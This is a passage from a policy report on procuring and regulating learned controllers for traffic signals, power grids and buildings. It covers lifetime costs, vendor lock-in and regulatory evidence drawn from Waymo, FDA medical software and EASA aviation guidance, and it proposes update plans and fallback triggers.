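A specification can exclude a learned controller before anyone compares prices. If a city asks for "SCOOT or equivalent" and specifies SCOOT's detector positions and settings, a bidder whose learned policy uses cameras and lacks those settings can't comply. Asking for "AI" instead excludes conventional systems that might do the job better.

Cities can avoid both by specifying results. For example, a tender could require that average delay stay below that of freshly retuned signals, that nobody on a side street wait more than 90 seconds, and that the old controller take over within one cycle if the sensors fail. The Federal Highway Administration published model documents to help agencies write down their needs this way. Industry people told Radin and colleagues that most local engineers couldn't tell a good adaptive system from a bad one before the documents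 came out, and that the new process brought in more vendors. One vendor complained that answering such a tender was more work than a direct sale.

Many agencies buy less carefully. Of the 45 that the National Academies surveyed for their 2010 synthesis, about a quarter considered only the system they chose, and about 12% fully ranked several systems. Contracts sometimes went to the lowest bidder.

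Choosing the bid with the lowest purchase price works badly for learned controllers, because much of the cost comes after installation. Suppose one bidder charges $60,000 plus $12,000 a year, and another charges $90,000 plus $5,000 a year. The first bidder wins on purchase price but costs $180,000 over ten years, compared with $140,000 for the second. A bidder can also lower its price by leaving out shadow running or local retraining, and the city may not notice until the first time it changes a lane. The city can make bids comparable by scoring them on ten-year cost and requiring a separate price for each of these tasks.

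### Connecting it to old equipment

In the National Academies' survey, adaptive systems took an average of 18 months to go from funding to full operation, and 30% of agencies needed more than two years. A two-year pilot grant could therefore run out before the controller has completed a year of normal operation.

Proprietary interfaces cause some of the delay. One agency in the survey removed its system after a trial period because the system couldn't communicate with the local signal controllers. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) describes two more cases in Pinellas County. An adaptive system called OPAC ran on its own circuit board, which lost contact with the signal controller's processor. The county dropped another system, RHODES, even though it had cut travel times by 14%. Operators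 had to configure it by editing text files, and support from the university that supplied it was unreliable.

RHODES worked but still failed as a purchase, which makes it a useful warning for anyone buying a learned controller from a start-up or a research group.

### Florida's eight corridors

Elefteriadou and colleagues measured eight Florida roads before and after the state installed one of two commercial adaptive systems, InSync or SynchroGreen. On average:

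- travel time along the main road fell by 9.4%;
- queues on the main road fell by 15.6%;
- queues on side streets grew by 17.0%, although about as many vehicles got through.

The benefits were 5.4 times the costs without counting crashes and 12.8 times with them. The second figure is less reliable because a single death can turn the crash benefit negative. Deaths similarly caused the two estimates for Interstate 24 to diverge.

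Traffic flow on Newberry Road in Gainesville got worse, and the system was removed soon after installation. The road has 12 signals in less than a mile and a half, and the short gaps between them interfered with detection. Across the eight roads, the gains were larger where traffic was lighter and signals were farther apart. A city that tries a new controller on its most congested street, with signals close together, may be testing it where it is least likely to work.

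The team also interviewed the staff who ran the systems. They said that cameras and detectors need regular checks, that the software needs updates and a budget for them, and that operators need at least five days of training. Sites did better where the vendor had installed the system and done the first tuning. The staff's satisfaction matched the measured results fairly well, which makes both more credible. The report concludes that cities need to keep managing adaptive control after it is installed.

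### Why agencies switched systems off

Five of the 45 agencies in the National Academies' survey had shut down their adaptive systems. The first had a poor detector layout. The second faced budget cuts, staff moves and roadworks that tore out detectors, all at the same time. The third returned most of its signals to conventional control after operational problems, and the fourth couldn't make the system work with its motorway ramp signals. The fifth found no benefit and had trouble with both hardware and software.

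Most systems survived, though. The synthesis puts the share still running at 90% to 95% of those installed over the previous 20 years.

Pilots with outside funding seem to have lasted less well. The Federal Highway Administration funded the first four sites for ACS Lite, a system it had designed to be cheap, and at least two didn't keep it running. At one of these, in Gahanna, Ohio, the test reduced delay and stops at peak hours, and the staff were interested and cooperative. But once the federal team left, the city lacked the staff to maintain the system and judged the benefits too small to justify hiring or training more. An engineer elsewhere told Radin and colleagues that learning an adaptive system properly would take four months, which the engineer didn't have.

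A learned controller needs the same upkeep as a conventional one, plus some of its own. When a camera moves or a bus lane opens, someone has to check whether the policy still works and perhaps retrain it, and few signal departments employ anyone who can. The vendor will usually do it for a fee, so the buyer depends on the vendor staying in business. A young software firm may last five years, but cities keep signal cabinets for 15 or 20 years and railways keep interlockings even longer.

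A city can prepare for its supplier disappearing by signing a contract that lets it keep running the last approved policy and requires the supplier to hand over copies of the trained network, the simulator model and the training settings. Another firm could then take over. The old controller has to stay installed as the fallback anyway, so the city can at least go back to using it.

### Why a grid company may prefer a new line

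Grid companies have a different problem, caused by how regulators set their prices. In the traditional American system, a company may charge customers for its running costs plus a return on the money it has invested in equipment. Suppose a line is overloaded for a few hundred hours a year. A $20 million upgrade with an allowed return of 7% earns the company $1.4 million in its first year, on top of depreciation. A learned controller that prevents the same overloads for $500,000 a year in licences and staff earns no return. If that expense starts between price reviews, it may reduce profit until the next one.

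The return isn't all profit, since the company has to pay lenders and shareholders for the $20 million. It has an incentive to build only when the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising the money. But a second bias also favors building over buying a controller. In many places, companies pass the cost of redispatching power stations on to customers, so a controller that cuts this cost saves the company little.

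Regulators can let utilities earn a return on software as well as on physical equipment. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lets network companies earn a return on a preset share of their total spending, whether it goes on cables or software. Some American states let utilities treat certain software contracts as investments.

Innovation funds such as Ofgem's Strategic Innovation Fund make it much easier to try a learned controller. Ofgem's fund pays for projects in stages, from a feasibility study to a full demonstration, so customers across the country share the risk that an idea fails. But it doesn't pay to keep the controller running years later, and a company that would earn more from a new power line still has a reason to stop after the demonstration.

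It is hard to tell how much these incentives have held back learned controllers, because safety reviews and dispatchers' lack of trust also hold them back. Swissgrid built its autopilot even though most of the savings go to its customers.

### Owners, tenants and public buildings

In a rented building, the person who buys the controller often isn't the one who pays for energy. A controller that saves 13%, about the average in reliable commercial tests, would save $6,500 a year in an office with a $50,000 annual heating and cooling bill. If the tenant pays that bill, the owner buys the controller and the tenant keeps the savings. Some leases let the owner recover the cost from the tenant's savings, but many don't.

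An owner who pays the energy bill still has to know what the controller costs, but only 13 of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss the difficulties involved. In the example, a controller that costs $20,000 to install would pay for itself in just under six years if it cost $3,000 a year to run, but never if it cost $7,000 a year. An owner can't tell which case applies from the published savings alone.

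Schools, universities and government offices often own their buildings and pay the energy bills, which removes the split between owner and tenant. A similar split can arise between departments, when one department's capital budget buys the controller and another's energy budget gets the saving.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), landlord to much of the federal government, tests new products through its Green Proving Ground programme, including software that optimises chiller plants. The programme installs the products in federal buildings and has national laboratories measure the results. This is a better pilot for a vendor than most, because the host owns many more buildings and could buy the product for them.

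### Federal rules on buying high-impact AI

American federal agencies now have to follow two April 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memos apply to federal landlords such as GSA and to federal power agencies such as the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. They don't bind cities, states or private utilities.

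OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presumes that AI is "high-impact" if an agency relies mainly on it for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, government facilities or traffic control systems. An agency can decide that a particular use doesn't qualify, but has to document why. It might be able to exclude a controller that only chooses how long lights stay green, while a separate conflict monitor guards against conflicting signals. Having a person approve each action wouldn't be enough to exclude a controller, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

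For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, monitor performance, train the operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also let people appeal decisions that affect them, when appropriate, though it is hard to see how this would work for a traffic signal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, so the full requirements first apply to these projects when the pilot is due to become permanent.

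The definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. It would cover a learned controller but probably not SCATS, even if both did the same job.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers the purchase, for tenders issued from about the end of September 2025 and for older contracts that an agency renews after that. Several of its terms answer problems that adaptive signals ran into:

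- Agencies should describe the results they want rather than the method, and test products before the award as far as practicable.
- Contracts must protect the agency from dependence on one vendor, for example through rights to the code and models produced under the contract.
- The agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, using its own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see.
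- OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor restore the old version if it fails them.

More terms may come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for contracts that supply AI. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would set rules on data rights, disclosure, security and performance, and was still a proposal in April 2026. A separate federal policy makes vendors of large language models explain how they built and trained them, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. That policy would matter for a signal controller only if a federal agency bought one that runs on a language model, like the one in China.

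A city can copy the useful parts without being bound by any of this. For instance, it can test controllers on hidden data at almost no cost. The city withholds a few months of its detector records from bidders, including a snowy week and a day with a broken sensor. Before signing a contract, it runs every bidder's controller in a simulation built from those records.

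## The evidence regulators have accepted for learned systems

A city that tests controllers on hidden data before buying one must still decide how much those tests prove. Regulators in other fields have faced the same question. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for learned systems in aviation.

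Authorities have nearly always wanted several kinds of evidence together, as far as published cases show:

| Evidence | Has an authority relied on it alone? |
|---|---|
| Simulation | No. California accepts it in support of changes to a permit, but only alongside miles on the road |
| Offline test data, such as stored scans | Yes. The FDA has for much of the software that reads medical images |
| Shadow running | No. Tennessee combined it with simulation and fixed guards |
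| Supervised service | No. California also requires a safety case |
| Incident statistics | No. They come mostly after launch, so they affect whether permission continues |
| Proof about a fixed safety layer | No known case, though the layer often spares the learned part from approval |
| Comparison with the old system | No. The FDA often compares software with a product already on sale, but wants test data too |

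The FDA can rely on stored scans because software that reads a scan doesn't change it. If the software gives the right answer on 1,000 old scans, it will probably do about as well on similar new ones. A traffic signal controller changes the queues it measures next, so old traffic records can't test it in the same way. The FDA's reliance on stored scans is the one clear case of an authority relying on a single kind of evidence, but this difference makes it a poor precedent for infrastructure.

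### Staged permits for driverless cars

Waymo uses learned software to run taxis without drivers. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for a deployment permit. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. These rules date from April 2026, and Waymo got its permit under earlier ones. A taxi service also needs approval from the state's utilities commission.

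Few companies get permission to run cars without a driver. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that have received one to test without a driver, and three that have received one to deploy without a driver. In 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless testing and deployment permits of one of the three, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety.

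The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, also requires a safety case. The safety case must cover hardware and software faults, the limits of the design, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must state where and in what conditions the cars can drive, and certify that they can't drive themselves anywhere else.

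The 50,000 miles prove very little about safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where it operates. At that rate, a car would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car twice as dangerous would still have a 69% chance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than people do, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The test stages can expose gross faults, but for subtler ones the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after launch.

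It therefore asks for a lot of reports. Each quarter, a company in Waymo's position reports its miles and every time a car got stuck. The company also files crash reports on the federal timetable and passes on police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as urgent. The cars must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision, and the company must keep that data for three years.

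### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its driverless cars. Over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, that is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate.

Waymo's method is fairly careful. It includes crashes that other drivers caused, and it adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

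IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute that American car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

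IIHS also concluded that the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. California's quarterly mileage reports provide the missing mileage for driving within the state.

MIT researcher Bryan Reimer raises another difficulty in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so versions no longer in use drove many of the miles. Strictly speaking, a record covering dozens of versions is evidence more about how Waymo develops and releases software than about the version on the road today.

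### The freeway bar of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV restricted the company, which paused its freeway rides.
- In June, Waymo recalled its software after federal regulators found that it didn't recognise construction zones on highways.
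- In July, the cars returned to freeways with updated software.
- On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- On 6 November, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the November incidents and no car hit anything. The DMV still called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

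The 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't conflict with the bar on freeway driving, because it comes from a comparison with human drivers that excludes freeways and so isn't evidence about freeway safety either way. Even a good average safety record on freeways would not have resolved the DMV's concern. The DMV had found that the cars repeatedly did something dangerous in a particular situation, and the first repair hadn't worked.

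Waymo's safety page doesn't compare its driverless cars with human drivers on freeways. If a comparison showed that the cars were safer, there would be a serious argument that barring them from freeways leads to more deaths, since human drivers replace them. The harm is probably small even so, because Waymo still provides over half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Passengers mostly lose time and pay more for longer routes.

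Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The rules don't require a specific number of miles. The company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied.

### Planned updates to medical software

The FDA can approve some changes to a learned model before anyone makes them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022.

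Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and has tested it on one make of scanner. It expects to retrain the model on more scans and to add a second make. The FDA's guidance asks for three things in the plan:

- a description of each planned change, here the retraining and the second scanner;
- a protocol for making it, including where the new data come from, how the company will retrain and test the model, what scores it has to reach and how the update gets to hospitals;
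- an assessment of the benefits and risks, such as whether learning the second scanner's images could make the model worse on the first.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a retrained version without applying again, but only if that version passes the plan's tests. The company would need a new application to use the software to diagnose a different condition and, generally, to loosen the tests.

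The evidence for the original device is often modest. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University found that, for 126 of 130 AI devices the FDA had authorised, the makers had reported only retrospective tests, which use existing data. With most such devices, a doctor also looks at the image being analysed.

The FDA saw stronger evidence for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, the manufacturer had run a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without it. Such a system resembles a controller in closed-loop operation rather than advisory mode, and it makes sense to ask for more evidence when nobody checks each result.

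### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA has no binding, detailed requirements specifically for learned systems. An applicant has to meet the ordinary certification rules for the aircraft or equipment and agree with the agency on how to show that a trained model meets them. The main guide is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper.

Under that guidance, an applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as altitude, light and weather. The applicant must then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one in the laboratory. The guidance also covers how people use the system and protection against remaining risk. It applies only to models that have stopped learning before approval.

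In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this into formal specifications. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). They include supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Most learned controllers for infrastructure use reinforcement learning instead, and a controller that acts without a person would go beyond Level 2.

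*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general specifications to each part of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal as a proposed amendment, along with a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

EASA doesn't seem to have certified a neural network for any job where a mistake could directly cause an accident. In aviation, ACAS X is the closest thing to a learned controller with an approval route. It warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its developers modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, as researchers do with a junction. A computer then calculated the value of each action in each state and stored the results in a table.

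ACAS X is a borderline case because engineers didn't write its table by hand, but no program learned it by trial and error either. The developers tested it in flight and in a very large number of simulated encounters. Manufacturers can get the equipment approved under a US Federal Aviation Administration standard. The table doesn't change in service, and engineers can look up any entry in it. A large neural network is much harder to inspect this way.

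### Who admitted the infrastructure controllers

| System | Who decided | Main evidence | Limits | What ends permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in California | DMV, plus the utilities commission for taxi service | Road tests and crash reports, now also a safety case | Approved areas and road types, with no freeways since 11 November | Unreasonable risk, an imminent hazard or misleading information |
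| Medical image software in the US | FDA | Offline tests, sometimes a clinical trial | One stated use, with only planned updates | A recall or withdrawal by the FDA |
| ACAS X | Aviation authorities | Simulated encounters and test flights | A fixed table, with a pilot normally flying the manoeuvre | An order from the authority |
| Interstate 24 speed limits | Tennessee | Simulation and ten weeks of shadow running | Four guards | The state's own decision |
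| Swissgrid's autopilot | Swissgrid | Advisory use and forecast errors | Balancing energy only, with an automatic reserve | Swissgrid's own decision |
| BCOOLER | The companies and facility managers | Tests on plant data, then live operation | Limits on commands and predicted measurements | Automatic fallback, or either company |
| VivaCity in Greater Manchester | The transport authority | Simulation, then street trials | Green times, within the usual signal safeguards | The end of the trial |
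| Voltage control in Jiangsu | State Grid | Studies on snapshots of the grid | Not clear from published accounts | Not published |

In the infrastructure cases, the organisation that approved the controller usually also wanted its benefits. Tennessee and Swissgrid may have judged well, but neither seems to have published a threshold at which it would switch its controller off. Other owners therefore can't use these approvals as a medical device maker can use an earlier FDA decision. They can copy the design and the tests, but they have to argue the case again for their own site.

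### What carries over to infrastructure

Infrastructure owners can't easily gather crash statistics like Waymo's. Suppose a typical junction has one injury crash a year, and a learned controller prevents a fifth of them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that, a city would need about 350 junction-years under each controller, or three and a half years with the learned controller at 100 junctions and the old one at another 100. Gathering such evidence for a national grid is even harder, because there is only one grid and large blackouts may be decades apart.

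Comparison with humans helps driverless cars a great deal, because people crash often enough for their crash rate to be measured. Swissgrid had a similar human baseline when it compared its autopilot's forecasts with those of its dispatchers. A learned signal controller would be compared with another machine, and nobody records how much that machine contributes to crashes. A learned interlocking would be compared with equipment designed to fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, so it could be far more reliable than any human and still be less safe than the existing equipment.

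Driverless cars and most infrastructure controllers can recover from many mistakes. California requires manufacturers to explain how a failing car will come to a controlled stop. A junction can return to its old signal timings, and a building stays comfortable for a while if the controller stops. A grid can't pause, so reversible actions matter more there.

California's partial restrictions would be easy to copy. The DMV can limit how many cars operate, or the hours, roads or weather in which they operate, without withdrawing the whole permit. A grid company could let a policy adjust voltages but not switch lines, or bar its use on days with planned maintenance.

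Rail's shared safety reporting would also work for learned signal controllers. French rail operators add more than 20,000 classified safety events a year to a national collection, according to EPSF. Owners of learned signal controllers could agree to publish the hours each version was in control, the number of times the fixed safety layer intervened and the number of fallbacks. If 20 cities reported in the same form, the next city to consider one would have a record that no single owner could collect.

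### What counts as a change

Regulators differ widely on when an updated system counts as a new one. The California DMV requires a company to apply again before it adds an area, road type or vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The company also has to drive another 25,000 test miles, or 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one. A new version of the driving software isn't one of these changes, and companies have to promise to update the software when safety requires it.

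A retrained policy would probably count as new logic under the North American grid rules and have to wait for a review, but it could be deployed the same day under California's rules.

For infrastructure, a plan like the FDA's seems the best of these. California's approach makes it easy to release fixes quickly, but Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after the July update. Requiring a review for every retraining would discourage owners from correcting a policy that no longer suits the system it controls.

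For a junction, a plan might allow up to four retrainings a year on recent detector data, with the same inputs, reward and limits. Before each release, the new version would have to:

1. keep average delay within 2% of the current version's on withheld traffic data, in a simulator that the supplier didn't use for training;
2. pass a fixed set of difficult cases, including a broken detector, a closed lane and every situation that has caused a fallback before;
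3. run in shadow mode for two weeks without asking the fixed safety layer to block more requests than the current version does.

A different camera type, a changed reward, wider limits or another junction would need new approval. The city would keep the previous version ready to restore.

Such a plan has two weaknesses that an owner should fix. First, if each version may be 2% worse than the one before, the policy could become 22% worse over ten releases without failing any test. The comparison should also include the version that the city first approved. Second, a bad version can pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a supplier that trains 20 of them and submits whichever one passes has a 64% chance of getting one through. The plan should limit the number of attempts or use new test data after each failure.

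### Which measurements should trigger fallback

Crashes are too rare to be the main trigger. If ten junctions together have ten injury crashes a year and a new policy doubles the rate, a city would expect ten in the first six months instead of five. There would be about a 3% chance of ten or more even at the old rate, so the city would have waited half a year for fairly good evidence of a serious problem. The DMV acted on cars driving into closed lanes without hitting anyone, which happens more often than crashes and gives an earlier warning.

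For signals, these measurements would give faster warnings. The thresholds are examples.

| Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Detector readings | Missing or unchanged for longer than is plausible | Old controller within one cycle |
| Queues outside the range in training | Five minutes | Old controller, with an alert to an engineer |
| Requests that the fixed layer changes or blocks | Three times the usual share for that hour | Old controller until an engineer has checked |
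| Drivers running red lights, or queues blocking the next junction | Twice the usual weekly number | Review, then perhaps the previous version |
| Average delay, adjusted for traffic | 10% worse than the old controller for four weeks | Previous version, or retuning |

The last measurement requires a fresh comparison, so a city could switch back to the old controller on a few randomly chosen days each month. That would also show whether the fallback still works.

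If the same policy version sets off a trigger at two junctions within an hour for the same reason, the city should consider replacing every copy with the old controller, since they all share the fault. Broken detectors are an exception because the fault is in that site's equipment.

### Learning in service

A policy that keeps learning in service could adapt to changes that a frozen one would miss, such as a new school or a gradual shift to working from home. BCOOLER's energy savings grew at one site while it was learning in service, though the learning may not have caused the increase.

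Continual learning makes faults harder to find and can create new ones. If a detector on a side road fails and reports no cars for three weeks, a frozen policy serves that road badly until someone repairs the detector. A policy that keeps learning may also learn to treat the road as nearly always empty, and continue to do so after the repair. It also has to experiment on real traffic, trying actions whose effects are uncertain, as BCOOLER did on real chillers.

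Regulators, including EPSF and EASA, have mostly insisted on frozen models. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates, but the manufacturer has to specify the changes and tests beforehand.

Releasing a frozen version every few months would probably give a road authority most of the benefit of learning in service, because traffic patterns usually change over seasons rather than hours. Learning in service is easier to justify in a building, where mistakes do little harm and the fallback is simple. Neither approach works well after a sudden change such as Switzerland's new pricing system, because the first weeks provide too little data to learn from, and the old controller or a dispatcher may have to take over until there is enough.
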